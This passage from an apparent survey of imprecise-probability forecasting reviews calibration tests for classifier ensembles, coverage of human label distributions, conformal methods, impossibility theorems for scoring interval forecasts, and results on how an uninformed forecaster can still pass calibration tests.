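2. On a separate part, combine the predictions with these weights and estimate the calibration error of the result.
3. Resample the inputs, draw an artificial label for each from its combined prediction, and estimate the error again. Repeat this 100 times, say. The combined predictor is calibrated for the artificial labels by construction, so these errors show what chance alone produces.
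4. Reject the null hypothesis if the real error is larger than 95% of the artificial ones (for a 5% test).

The network in step 1 minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(f_\lambda) + \gamma\,\hat g(f_\lambda),$$

where *ĝ* is the estimated calibration error, γ sets how much it counts, and 𝓛 is a proper scoring rule. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the true distribution. One example is the Brier score, which for two outcomes is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0).

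The score is included because a set can have many calibrated combinations, some as unhelpful as a weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day. Mortier and colleagues searched only for low calibration error, which could reduce accuracy. For one ensemble on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the plain average of the predictions was right 83% of the time, while the weighted average with the lowest calibration error was right 76% of the time.

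But the score can also lead the search away from a calibrated combination. The train model from earlier gives a late train a probability of 0.2 to 0.4 every day. Suppose the test data contain 200 wet days with 100 late trains and 200 dry days with 20. A constant forecast of 0.3 has no calibration error and an average Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better). A forecast of 0.4 on wet days and 0.2 on dry days scores 0.18 because it is closer to the observed rates of 0.5 and 0.1, but it still misses them by 0.1 on both kinds of day. If calibration error means the average gap, the search picks the second forecast over the constant one whenever γ is below 0.3.

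The test then rejects, because the real gap is 0.1, while the average gap with artificial labels stays below about 0.05 in 95% of repetitions. The rejection is a false alarm for the stated null hypothesis, because the constant 0.3 is a calibrated combination. It is still correct as a test of validity, since the interval is wrong every day. If a set is valid, the two parts of the loss do not conflict, because the true distribution is calibrated and has the best expected score. A small γ moves the test closer to a test of validity.

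### Constant and input-dependent weights

Our train is late on 10% of dry days and 50% of wet ones. Suppose predictor A gives a probability of lateness of 0.1 on dry days and 0.2 on wet days, and predictor B gives 0.3 and 0.5. A is exactly right on dry days and B on wet days, but no constant weighting of the two is calibrated. A weighting that depends on the weather is calibrated if it uses only A on dry days and only B on wet days.

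The two tests also set their thresholds differently. To set theirs, Mortier and colleagues combine the predictors with random weights in each repetition, generate artificial labels from that combination, and calculate its calibration error. On the real data, they search for the weights with the smallest error and compare this minimum with the threshold. This makes the test less likely to reject the null hypothesis, since a search on the artificial data would usually have found smaller errors there too. Jürgens and colleagues also point out that, with more than three predictors, random weights produce combinations concentrated in the middle of the credal set, so the artificial data hardly represent its edges.

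### Error rates in simulations

To measure how often the tests err, Jürgens and colleagues simulated data with known distributions. Each data set had 400 test cases, plus another 400 for learning the weights, and each test used 100 resamples. They repeated every experiment 100 times.

The two-class experiments used two predictors drawn as random smooth curves, and the ten-class experiments used ten predictors scattered around a common centre. When the null hypothesis was true, the labels came from a combination of the predictors, with weights that were either constant or varied with the input. This made those sets valid as well as calibrated, so the simulations do not measure how often the test rejects a set like the train model's.

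For the false cases with ten classes, they placed the true distribution at set distances outside the hull:

$$f^* = (1-\nu)\,f_b + \nu\,f_c, \qquad \nu = 0.01,\ 0.1 \text{ or } 0.2.$$

Here *f*_b is a point on the boundary of the credal set and *f*_c is a distribution that is certain of one class. At ν = 0.01, the true distribution is hard to distinguish from *f*_b. If *f*_b gives that class a probability of 0.1, the true probability is 0.109, so we expect 43.6 cases in 400 instead of 40, with a standard deviation of about 6.

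They compared four measures of calibration error. The first is the L2 error, the root-mean-square distance between predictions and smoothed observed frequencies. The second replaces the squared distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The third, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares the actual pairs of predictions and labels with pairs whose labels are drawn from the predicted distributions. The fourth, the kernel calibration error, checks whether cases with similar predictions have similar errors.

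With two classes, the new test's false-alarm rate was much closer to the chosen level than the older test's, which was below it. In some settings the new test exceeded the level. Both tests rejected every false set with three of the measures, even when the truth was very close to the hull, but missed a few with the kernel error. With ten classes, the new test kept to its level and missed fewer false sets than the old one, except with the kernel error. That measure gave unreliable results and low power, probably because the experiments used a faster version of it that forms only 200 of the 79,800 possible pairs from 400 cases.

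### Results for image classifiers

Jürgens and colleagues then tested ensembles on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. They used two network designs, ResNet-18 and VGG-19, and got ten predictions from each in three ways, using a deep ensemble, dropout at a rate of 0.2, and dropout at a rate of 0.5. A deep ensemble is ten networks trained from different starting weights. A dropout network is a single network that makes ten predictions with different random parts switched off. The table shows the number of rejections at the 5% level with learned weights.

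| | Kullback–Leibler error | L2 error |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

On CIFAR-100, whether the test rejects depends heavily on the error measure. Jürgens and colleagues suggest that the Kullback–Leibler error led to fewer rejections because training had minimized a closely related loss. Deep ensembles did best, with no rejections on CIFAR-10 and two out of four on CIFAR-100.

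In all 24 cases, a plain average of the ten predictions gave the same verdict as the learned weights. Either the predictors in these ensembles fail in the same places, so that no weighting can help, or the network did not find weights that would help.

Passing the test also doesn't show that a classifier is good. The ResNet-18 dropout network with a rate of 0.5 classified only 51% of CIFAR-10 images correctly and passed with both measures, while its VGG-19 counterpart classified 90% correctly and failed with both. The network that passed had the larger estimated Kullback–Leibler error, at 0.33 against 0.13. It could still pass because each classifier has its own threshold, computed from labels drawn from its combined predictions.

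Mortier and colleagues had earlier tested ensembles on six data sets, four of them with two network designs, for a total of ten cases. They tested for two weaker kinds of calibration. Confidence calibration requires only that the probability of the top-ranked class matches how often that class is correct, and classwise calibration checks each class separately. They rejected nine of the ten single networks for each kind, but only one of the ten deep ensembles for confidence calibration and six for classwise calibration. This comparison favours ensembles, because a set passes if any combination of its members does.

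### When the learned weights are slightly wrong

The null hypothesis is that a calibrated combination exists, but the test checks only the combination that the network found. Jürgens and colleagues acknowledge that if the network learned imperfect weights, the test can reject a set that does contain a calibrated combination. They attribute the excess false alarms with two classes to this.

More test data can make this worse. Suppose the true probability is 0.3 for every input and lies inside the credal set, but the learned weights give 0.32. With 400 test cases, a test at the 5% level rejects this combination about 13% of the time. With 10,000 cases, it rejects the combination about 99% of the time, even though the set is valid. Learning the weights on the test data would cause the opposite error, because the weights would fit the noise and make the combination look better calibrated than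 it is.

A rejection is therefore only as convincing as the search for weights that produced it. Jürgens and colleagues write that their test can safely detect invalid sets, but that holds only if the weights are accurate enough for the size of the test set. A betting test that treats each input as one round avoids this problem, because its false-alarm rate stays low for a valid set however badly the bettor guesses. Against the train model, a bettor who knew the weather and both true rates would need about 105 days to multiply their money by 20.

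### Comparing a sample with a credal set

Given many observations from the same distribution, we can test directly whether that distribution lies in a credal set. *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Chau, Schrab and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a scientist with insulin measurements from several German hospitals. Nobody knows how to weight the hospitals to represent the country, so the scientist uses the convex hull of their distributions as a credal set. Measurements from Chinese hospitals give a second credal set.

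They test four null hypotheses: that a single distribution belongs to a credal set, that one set contains another, that two sets are equal, and that two sets overlap. The first corresponds to validity at a single input. To test it, they split every sample in two. They use one half to find the mixture of hospitals closest to the distribution in question, as measured by MMD, which with a suitable kernel is zero only if the two distributions are equal. They use the other half to build a sample from that mixture and run an ordinary two-sample test. This test pools the two samples, shuffles them many times, and checks whether the original difference between them is unusually large compared with the differences after shuffling.

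This procedure also has to estimate weights before testing them. Chau and colleagues found that a fixed split of the data, such as half and half, can produce too many false alarms. The estimation error shrinks as the samples grow, but the test also becomes sensitive to smaller errors. They therefore give the estimation step a growing share of the data, and prove that the false-alarm rate then approaches the chosen level while the power against any fixed alternative approaches 1. Jürgens and colleagues split the data in half in their simulations, so using more of the data to learn the weights might reduce their false alarms as well.

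For a classifier, this approach would need many labels for the same photograph. If the interval for "cat" is 0.2 to 0.4 and the true probability is 0.5, an ordinary 5% test needs about 150 labels to reach a power of 0.8. With 51 labels, its power is about 0.39.

### Coverage of human label distributions

A few data sets have dozens of labels per input. CIFAR-10H contains 511,400 labels from 2,571 online workers for the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, or about 51 per image. ChaosNLI has 100 labels for each of several thousand sentence pairs. Each label is one person's judgement of whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

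Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration*, trained models on ordinary single labels and then treated the shares of human labels as the true distributions. They measured two quantities. Coverage is the fraction of inputs whose true distribution lies in the predicted set, so a valid predictor has coverage 1. Efficiency rewards tight sets:

$$\text{efficiency} = 1 - \text{average of } (\overline{p}_k - \underline{p}_k) \text{ over all classes and inputs}.$$

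The vacuous forecast has coverage 1 and efficiency 0. A precise forecast has efficiency 1 and almost no coverage, since it would have to match the true distribution exactly. Efficiency can look high when there are many classes. If a set gives "cat" 0.6 to 0.9, "dog" 0.1 to 0.4 and eight other classes probability 0, its efficiency is 0.94, even though the intervals for "cat" and "dog" are wide.

The paper's own method starts from one trained network. It raises or lowers the network's raw score for a class until the likelihood of the training data falls to a chosen fraction α of its original value. The probabilities reached in each direction are the ends of that class's interval. A lower α gives wider sets. Training took 2,136 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with 21,363 for a standard ensemble of ten networks.

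On CIFAR-10H, the new method could match or beat three of its five rivals on both coverage and efficiency. At high coverage, it also did better than a fourth, an ensemble built on the same likelihood principle. On ChaosNLI, no method was best everywhere. Two methods that take the range of an ensemble's or network's outputs as the set reached only low coverage, so their tight sets missed most of the human distributions. The new method could produce almost any balance between coverage and efficiency, depending on α. But the user has to choose α, and without repeated labels they can't directly measure the coverage a given α achieves.

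*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison on CIFAR-10H, using a method that widens the set when few training images resemble the input. The method's sets kept high coverage with good efficiency. The paper also contains a simulated driving task in which the truth is known, so we can calculate coverage exactly. Entering a hazard cell causes a crash with probability 0.1. The model keeps every crash probability whose likelihood is at least 0.15 times the highest. These probabilities form an interval that, in large samples, should contain the truth about 95% of the time. With 20 observations, coverage is only about 87%. If none of the 20 is a crash, which has probability 0.12, the interval runs from 0 to 0.09 and misses the truth. It also misses after six or more crashes.

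### How well annotators stand in for a true distribution

Fifty-one labels give a noisy estimate of a distribution. Suppose the true probability of "cat" is 0.7 and a model predicts an interval of 0.65 to 0.75. This interval contains the true probability, but the share of "cat" labels falls outside it about 45% of the time with 51 labels and about 23% of the time with 100. With 51 labels and an interval of 0.6 to 0.8, the share falls outside about 13% of the time. Narrow sets therefore get lower measured coverage even when they are valid, and a comparison of methods will tend to favour those with wider sets.

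Rare labels cause a further distortion. If a class has a true probability of 0.01, the chance that none of 51 people chooses it is about 0.6. The measured share is then 0, and any set with a positive lower probability for that class counts as a miss. Ordinary classification networks give every class a positive probability, so a set built from finitely many of them can never cover an image on which all annotators agree, unless the software rounds small probabilities to zero or allows some tolerance.

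More annotators would reduce the noise, but it would still be unclear what their answers measure. The workers who labelled CIFAR-10H differ in skill and attention. They may also make the same mistake, so if 60% of them call a blurred animal a cat, it does not follow that 60% of such pictures show cats. Löhr and colleagues call the shares of people who chose each label approximations of the true distributions. That seems fair for a model meant to predict how people will label a picture, but less fair for one meant to predict what the picture shows. The problem is smaller in ChaosNLI, since human judgement of the sentences is arguably what a model should predict there.

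Artificial labels avoid both difficulties. For tabular data, Hofman and colleagues trained a random forest and treated its predictions as the true distributions. They trained another model on labels drawn from these distributions, then checked whether its credal sets for the test cases contained the forest's predictions. This measures coverage exactly, but only for data whose labels follow a random forest's predictions. Distributions are still uncommon as test targets, and Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) write in their paper on *probly*, a software package for uncertainty methods, that existing benchmarks had not explored them systematically.

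### Covering the outcome instead

Conformal prediction offers a guarantee with only one label per input, because its sets are meant to contain the outcome, not its distribution. The user chooses a score for how badly a label fits a prediction and calculates it for *m* held-out labelled cases. For a target of 90%, the prediction set contains every label whose score is at most the ⌈0.9(*m* + 1)⌉-th smallest held-out score, which is the 90th smallest when *m* = 99. If those 99 cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely, the score of the new case's actual label is among the 90 smallest of the 100 with probability at least 0.9, and the set then contains that label.

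The guarantee holds only on average over inputs. A forecaster who predicts "on time" every day for our train is right on 70% of days, which satisfies a 70% guarantee, but is right on 90% of dry days and 50% of wet ones. We also can't tell from the guarantee whether a probability of 0.2 to 0.4 for a late train is correct.

A valid credal set gives more information than a conformal set of labels. If the credal set assigns "cat or dog" a lower probability of 0.95 for some photograph, the photograph's label will be cat or dog with probability at least 0.95. A conformal set of labels cannot be converted back into a valid credal set in this way.

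*CREDO* (Cabezas, Sloman and colleagues, 2026) combines credal sets with conformal calibration for numerical outcomes. It starts with a set of plausible distributions for each input and takes the range between their lowest and highest relevant quantiles. Conformal calibration then moves both ends of that range by the same amount for every input. Because this step corrects for errors in the credal set, the final interval contains the outcome with the target probability even if the set was badly wrong. Good coverage is therefore no evidence for the credal set. The size of the correction is more informative, because a large expansion suggests that the original range was too narrow.

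Conformal calibration can also cover distributions, if each held-out case comes with a distribution instead of a single label. Hofman and colleagues cite 2024 work by Javanmardi and colleagues that builds credal sets with such guarantees. When the distributions come from human labels, the guarantee applies to the share of annotators who chose each label. It holds on average over inputs, so at a 90% level one set in ten may still miss, and the misses may all fall on the hardest inputs.

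## How a forecaster can pass without knowing anything

The vacuous forecast has perfect coverage and leaves a sceptic nothing to bet on. Studies of classifiers therefore report tightness as well as coverage, but these two figures don't determine how much extra tightness should make up for a given loss of coverage. A single score would determine this, if a suitable one existed.

An ignorant forecaster who knows how the test works can still pass, even if the test rewards precision, by adjusting each forecast to the record so far. These forecasts can be narrow, or even exact, and agree with the observed frequencies on any sequence of outcomes.

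### From exact forecasts to midpoints

A proper scoring rule is called strictly proper if no other report has as good an expected score as the honest one. The Brier score has this property. If an event has probability *p* and the forecaster reports *r*, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-r)^2 + (1-p)r^2 = p(1-p) + (r-p)^2,$$

and the last term is zero only when *r* = *p*. The score also rewards knowledge. For the commuter train, someone who forecasts 0.3 every day has an average penalty of 0.21, while someone who checks the weather and forecasts the true rates, 0.1 on dry days and 0.5 on wet ones, has an average of 0.17.

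The obvious way to score an interval is to apply the same formula to its midpoint. Spiegelhalter, Franklin and Bull (2013) did this in *Assessment, criticism and improvement of imprecise subjective probabilities for a medical expert system*, which describes a project from the late 1980s. Three paediatric cardiologists gave ranges for 999 probabilities, such as a 30% to 40% chance that a newborn with a certain heart defect would be grunting. The ranges covered 27 diseases and 24 questions that a hospital would ask over the telephone. The researchers then compared the midpoints with the records of 200 babies. Most of the judgements were reliable but too extreme. The doctors had given 3,210 answers a probability of zero, and 74 of those answers occurred.

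The widths had no effect on the score, but they affected how quickly the system learned. Spiegelhalter and colleagues treated a range of 30% to 40% as worth 91 earlier cases, because a sample that size has a standard error of 5 percentage points. A range half as wide would have counted as about four times as many cases, so new data would have changed it more slowly. This was a sensible use of imprecision, but it did not test whether the doctors' widths were right. Under midpoint scoring, an interval from 0 to 1 gets the same penalty as an exact forecast of 0.5.

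### The impossibility theorems

In *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (2011), Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane extended the Brier score to forecasts that give a lower and an upper probability. In 2012 they proved that no continuous, real-valued score for such forecasts is strictly proper. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler generalize this theorem slightly and present it as a conflict between six premises.

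| Premise | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Imprecision | A forecast can be a set of numbers between 0 and 1 |
| Extensionality | The penalty depends only on the forecast and on whether the event happens |
| Quantifiability | The penalty is a single non-negative number |
| Continuity | Similar intervals get similar penalties |
| Admissibility | Anyone who finds a forecast acceptable also accepts any other forecast whose penalty is at least as low whatever happens |
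| Strict immodesty | A rational person finds only their own forecast acceptable |

A short argument shows why the premises clash. The interval from 0.2 to 0.4 can be moved continuously around a loop by raising its upper end to 0.6, then raising its lower end to 0.4, and then sliding the whole interval back to where it started. Along this loop, the penalty each interval would get if the event did not happen changes continuously and returns to its starting value, so two different intervals, *A* and *B*, must share the same penalty. If the event does happen, one of them, say *B*, gets a penalty no higher than the other's. *B* is then at least as good as *A* whatever happens, so by admissibility a person whose forecast is *A* must also accept *B*. Strict immodesty forbids this.

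Precise forecasts avoid this problem because they lie on a line. As the forecast moves from 0 to 1, the penalty for an event that does not happen can keep rising, so no two forecasts receive the same penalty. An interval's two ends can move separately, which makes loops possible.

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler then ask which premise to give up. Their intended readers, philosophers who judge beliefs only by their closeness to the truth, are committed to extensionality and admissibility. Giving up continuity is unattractive because the loop can be arbitrarily small and lie anywhere among the intervals, so the penalty would have to jump within every region of intervals, however small. Allowing infinite penalties does not help either, because the argument still works.

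The philosopher James Joyce would give up the requirement that a single number measure the inaccuracy of an imprecise belief (quantifiability). On one version of this view, an interval from 1/3 to 2/3 gets a set of penalties, one for each number in it. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler reply that the same reasoning would apply to precise beliefs about several subjects. Someone may correctly believe that it rains a lot in Seattle but wrongly believe that Munich is in northern Germany, and there is no purely factual way to combine these into one degree of accuracy.

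Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler choose to weaken strict immodesty, so that people should find their own forecast acceptable but may find others acceptable too. This leaves infinitely many possible scores, including one that gives every forecast a penalty of 7. To exclude such cases, they require that a set whose members are all closer to the truth gets a lower penalty. Adding members further from the truth must not lower the penalty, and adding closer ones must not raise it. They prove that any score that meets these conditions and the remaining premises treats each set as if it were one number between its lower and upper ends, as midpoint scoring does. They accept this result because they think an interval expresses the quality of the evidence, which they consider separate from accuracy.

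Schoenfield (2017), in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, reaches a similar conclusion from other premises. The example is a coin whose chance of landing heads is known only to lie between 0.05 and 0.95. Many defenders of imprecise probability hold that this evidence requires an interval. Schoenfield measures accuracy from 0 to 1, with 1 the best, and makes three assumptions:

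- For precise forecasts, the measure is continuous and gives the best and worst values to forecasts that are certain and right or certain and wrong.
- No set of probabilities is more accurate than a perfect forecast or less accurate than a completely wrong one.
- No forecast made up of genuine probabilities is dominated, which means that no alternative is at least as accurate whatever happens and more accurate in some case.

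For any interval forecast for heads, some precise forecast is exactly as accurate whether the coin lands heads or tails. As a precise forecast for heads moves from 0 to 1, its accuracy if the coin lands heads goes continuously from 0 to 1, so at some point it equals the interval's accuracy in that case. The two forecasts must then be equally accurate if the coin lands tails, since otherwise one would dominate the other. Schoenfield adds the principle that nobody can be required to hold a belief if, on every acceptable measure, some alternative is never less accurate. So accuracy alone cannot require an interval. Schoenfield argues that this is still true if accuracy is measured with something other than numbers.

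If a score for two-outcome events satisfies Schoenfield's assumptions, every interval forecast has a precise counterpart that gets the same total score on every possible log. A tester using such a score therefore can't show from any log that the forecaster was right to give an interval.

Singh and colleagues prove a more severe result for general credal sets. They require an honest report to have an expected penalty at least as low as any other report's, under every distribution the forecaster considers possible. The vacuous forecast is the honest report for someone who considers every distribution possible, including those that give one outcome probability 1. Its penalty must therefore be at least as low as any other forecast's, whatever the outcome. But someone with a narrower credal set must also do at least as well in expectation by reporting that set as by reporting the vacuous forecast.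 The two reports must then have equal penalties for every outcome that the narrower set allows, so the score cannot reward the forecaster for being more precise.

### Choosing a score to suit the forecaster

Konek (2019), in *IP Scoring Rules*, replies that a score should make some sets dominated. A wide interval reduces the risk of a large error, while a narrow one can come closer to the truth, and people may reasonably disagree about how to weigh these aims. Konek's scores therefore contain a weight α. For an ordinary penalty *I*, such as the Brier score, the penalty of a credal set *C* is

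$$I_\alpha(C) = \alpha \min_{p \in C} I(p) + (1-\alpha)\max_{p \in C} I(p).$$

The first term is the penalty of the member closest to the truth, and the second is the penalty of the member furthest from it. A high α gives priority to avoiding error. The table shows the penalties for four forecasts. Each forecast is centred on 0.5, so its penalty is the same whether or not the event happens.

| Weight α | 0.5 exactly | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0 to 1 |
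|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0 |

With α = 0.5, the exact forecast is best. Among intervals centred on 0.5, the best is 0.4 to 0.6 with α = 0.6, 0.3 to 0.7 with α = 0.7, and the vacuous forecast with α = 1. Konek shows that every interval is undominated for some α. Apart from the certain forecasts 0 and 1, each interval is undominated for at most one value of α from 0.5 upwards.

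Konek represents attitude to risk with a second weight, β, rather than with α. This weight determines how much a person choosing between forecasts cares about the worst possible score compared with the best. For cautious values of both weights, an imprecise forecast ranks highest.

These scores can reward intervals, but the reward depends on α rather than on the evidence. For the coin that landed heads in exactly half of two million flips, with α = 0.6, announcing 0.4 to 0.6 still scores better than announcing 0.5, whichever way the next flip lands. Konek accepts that two people with the same evidence may give intervals of different widths because they have different priorities. But a tester usually wants the width to reflect what the forecaster knows, and this score does not measure that.

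Konek also answers the worry that such scores do not encourage honesty. The evaluator can learn about the forecaster's priorities by other means and then choose a score to match. Konek points out that even the Brier score for precise forecasts needs some tailoring. Suppose a person with 3 pounds has probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 for three outcomes, and values money logarithmically. If they must pay their Brier penalty in pounds, they do best to report about 0.14, 0.24 and 0.62. Tailoring an imprecise score, however, requires the evaluator to find out much more, including roughly how wide an interval the forecaster ought to give.

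### Scoring by decisions

Fröhlich and Williamson also abandon the idea of a universal score. Their score depends on a decision, as does their definition of calibration as fair insurance. The user again takes the action with the smallest upper expected loss under the forecast. The score is that action's expected loss under the least favourable distribution in *C*, the credal set that describes how the data arise. Fröhlich and Williamson prove that no forecast that stays the same for every input scores better than *C*.

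It can tie, however. Suppose the event has a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and the user must name a number *a* and suffer the squared error. If the probability is *p*, the expected loss is

$$p(1-a)^2 + (1-p)a^2 = a^2 + p(1-2a).$$

At *a* = 0.5, the expected loss is 0.25 for every *p*. A lower number has an expected loss above 0.25 when *p* is 0.6, and a higher one does when *p* is 0.4. A cautious user who reads "0.4 to 0.6" will therefore name 0.5, as will one who reads an exact forecast of 0.5 or the vacuous forecast, "0 to 1". All three forecasts score 0.25, so squared error can't be used to rank them.

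Some decisions distinguish the forecast "0.4 to 0.6" from both the vacuous forecast "0 to 1" and the exact forecast 0.5. Suppose the event would cost the user 100 euros, and the user buys insurance only if it costs less than the highest expected loss the forecast allows. That loss is 60 euros under the interval, 100 under the vacuous forecast and 50 under the exact one. If insurance costs 70 euros, the user declines it under the interval but buys it under the vacuous forecast. If it costs 55 euros, the user buys it under the interval but declines it under the exact forecast, although the true expected loss could be as high as 60. The interval therefore beats the vacuous forecast when insurance costs 70 euros and the exact forecast when it costs 55.

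The same idea works for any rival. If two credal sets have different closed convex hulls, some gamble has a different upper expectation under each. Suppose the user must accept either that gamble as a loss or a fixed loss that lies between the two upper expectations. The true set then leads to a better choice than the rival does. This is Fröhlich and Williamson's result that for every rival set, some loss function strictly favours the true one.

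For every loss function, some credal set ties with a precise forecast from its own convex hull. But with three or more actions, every precise forecast sometimes does worse than the credal set. Suppose that one of two roads is flooded, and that it is the north road with probability 0.4 to 0.6. Choosing the flooded road costs 100 euros, while a ferry costs 55. Under any precise forecast, one of the roads has an expected loss of at most 50, so the traveller never takes the ferry and may face a true expected loss of 60. Under the interval forecast, both roads have an upper expected loss of 60, so the traveller takes the ferry and pays 55. This advantage would disappear if the traveller could choose a road by tossing a coin, because the expected loss would then be 50 whatever the probability.

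Testers should therefore score an imprecise forecast on several decisions, without telling the forecaster in advance which ones. They also need data from the different distributions in *C*, as when Fröhlich and Williamson treated each American state as a separate distribution. A single average over a log that mixes these distributions can't show how well the forecast does in the worst case.

### Drawing lots to get an honest answer

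Singh and colleagues avoid their own impossibility result by letting the decision-maker communicate with the forecaster. The decision-maker needs a rule for turning a credal set into one decision, such as averaging its members' expected utilities or taking only the lowest. The forecaster receives a fixed fee plus a share of the decision-maker's gains.

If the decision-maker reveals the rule beforehand, an honest report is at least as good as any other, but it may not be the only best one. For example, if the rule gives equal weight to the two ends of an interval, a forecaster who believes "0.4 to 0.6" can report 0.5 and get the same payment. Singh and colleagues prove that an honest report is never the only best one under any announced rule that respects unanimous preferences within the set.

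Singh and colleagues therefore have the decision-maker announce only a probability distribution over rules, and draw one rule after receiving the report. When the report is an interval from *l* to *u*, each rule can be a weight λ between 0 and 1, and the decision-maker acts as if the probability were (1 − λ)*l* + λ*u*. Both ends of the report matter because the forecaster does not know which λ will be drawn. Singh and colleagues prove that honest reporting is then strictly best if every weighting is possible and the decision-maker has a unique best action for each precise distribution.

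We can check this with the Brier score and a λ drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. A forecaster who believes "0.4 to 0.6" uses the same λ as the decision-maker to turn that belief into a single probability. The expected penalty, averaged over all draws, is about 0.247 for an honest report, 0.250 for a report of 0.5, and 0.300 for the vacuous forecast. The honest report has the lowest penalty because it makes the decision-maker's probability match the forecaster's own for every λ.

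This depends on the forecaster accepting the decision-maker's λ as a way to weigh their own uncertainty. Suppose the event has a single probability that doesn't depend on the draw. The honest interval then makes the decision-maker's number vary randomly around 0.5, which adds about 0.003 to the average penalty whether or not the event happens. For any log of outcomes, the expected penalty per event is therefore 0.253 for the interval and 0.250 for a forecast of exactly 0.5. A forecaster who cares about the actual payments, or about their worst case, does better by reporting 0.5. The mechanism can elicit a belief from someone who reasons in the intended way, but the outcomes can't be used to tell whether the interval was better than its midpoint.

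### Calibrated against any sequence

A forecaster who knows nothing can also pass with precise probabilities, unless an adversary can predict the forecasts and choose the outcomes. The adversary would make the event happen whenever the forecast is 0.5 or less and prevent it whenever the forecast is higher. The event would then occur on every day with a low forecast and never on a day with a high one.

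In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that randomizing removes this obstacle. The forecaster assigns probabilities to several possible forecasts and draws one. An adversary who picks the outcomes may know these probabilities and the past record, but must choose each outcome before seeing the draw. They proved that such a forecaster can be calibrated in the long run, whatever the sequence of outcomes. Later authors extended this to calibration on selected subsequences.

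Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that many tests besides calibration have the same weakness. Suppose a test lasts for a fixed number of rounds and has a false-alarm rate of 5%. We can treat this as a game between a forecaster, who picks a complete theory of the outcomes, and nature, which picks a sequence of outcomes, possibly at random. A forecaster who knew nature's probability of picking each sequence could announce those probabilities as their theory. That theory would be true, so it would pass with probability at least 95%.

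John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that, in a game of this kind, it makes no difference which side reveals its random strategy first. The test's low false-alarm rate, which protects forecasters who know the truth, therefore also allows an ignorant forecaster to pass by drawing theories at random in a suitable way. Against every sequence, the probability of passing is at least 95%, or as close to that as we like.

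Vovk and Shafer (2005), in *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible*, apply the argument to betting. The sceptic may use any strategy but must announce, before each forecast, what they would bet at each possible price. The forecaster can then keep the sceptic from becoming infinitely rich, with probability 1 under the forecaster's randomization, no matter how the outcomes are chosen.

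Suppose that in one round the sceptic will buy one ticket if the price is at most 0.5 and sell one if it is higher. If the forecaster sets a fixed price, an adversary who chooses the outcome can always give the sceptic a gain of at least 0.5. If the forecaster instead tosses a fair coin to choose between 0.50 and 0.51, the sceptic's expected gain is only 0.005, whether or not the event happens. A smaller gap between the two prices reduces this gain, and if the gap halves in every round, the total expected gain stays small however long the game lasts.

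When the size of the bet changes continuously with the price, the forecaster does not need to randomize. If the sceptic would buy at some prices and sell at others, there is a price in between at which they would do neither, and the forecaster announces it. If the sceptic would buy at every price, the forecaster announces 1, and if they would sell at every price, the forecaster announces 0. In both cases the bet cannot make money.

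The forecaster can deal with many tests at once by treating them as a single bettor. A sceptic who splits their money between several strategies becomes infinitely rich if any one of them makes unlimited money, so the forecaster only has to prevent this sceptic from becoming infinitely rich. Vovk and Shafer add that this is less impressive in practice if the sceptic combines too many strategies, because the sceptic's wealth then grows more slowly than it would under the best strategy alone.

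Much of this success comes from the sceptic having to announce a betting plan before the forecast. A sceptic who has learned that tomorrow's train will be late will plan to buy a bet on lateness at any price below 1, and announcing that plan reveals what they know. In the earlier betting tests, the sceptic chose a gamble after the forecast, without first showing the forecaster a plan. That removes the forecaster's defence, but it doesn't help a sceptic who has no idea what the forecaster is getting wrong.

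### Narrow intervals instead of chance

Imprecise forecasts make it even easier to appear calibrated. In *Faster online calibration without randomization*, Gupta and Ramdas (2022) study a forecaster who announces two nearby probabilities, or equivalently a narrow interval. The outcome counts towards the upper probability's record if the event happens and towards the lower one's if it does not, so the scorer always uses the end closer to the outcome.

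Divide the range from 0 to 1 into *m* equal bins. With ten bins, the forecaster uses only the midpoints 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, and keeps a record for each. A record is in order if the observed frequency lies within the midpoint's own bin. For example, the event should have happened in 30% to 40% of the rounds recorded at 0.35. The forecaster then follows a simple procedure:

1. If any record is in order, or still empty, announce its midpoint as an exact forecast.
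2. Otherwise, find two neighbouring midpoints where the frequency is too high at the lower one and too low at the upper one, and announce the interval between them.

Suppose it has rained on 45% of the days recorded at 0.35, and on 38% of those recorded at 0.45. If the forecaster now announces 0.35 to 0.45, either outcome improves the record. A dry day counts towards 0.35 and lowers a frequency that was too high, while a rainy day counts towards 0.45 and raises a frequency that was too low.

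Such a pair always exists when step 2 needs one. If the frequency is wrong, it can only be too high in the lowest bin and too low in the highest. Somewhere between them, a midpoint where the frequency is too high must therefore be followed by one where it is too low.

Gupta and Ramdas measure error as the average gap between each midpoint and its observed frequency, weighted by how often the midpoint was used. They ignore errors up to half a bin's width. They prove that with *m* bins, the remaining error after *T* rounds is at most *m*/*T* for any sequence of outcomes, even if an adversary chooses each outcome after seeing the forecast. With ten bins and 1,000 rounds, that is at most 0.01. For forecasters who randomize over exact forecasts, they prove that the worst-case expected error shrinks no faster than 1/√*T*.

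So rewarding narrow intervals would not reveal that this forecaster knows nothing. With 100 bins, no interval is wider than 0.01, and after 100,000 rounds the remaining error is at most 0.001. Yet the forecaster uses only past outcomes and a bookkeeping rule. Judging an interval by the end closer to the outcome is also lenient, because without the limit on width, a forecaster could announce 0 to 1 in every round and have no error.

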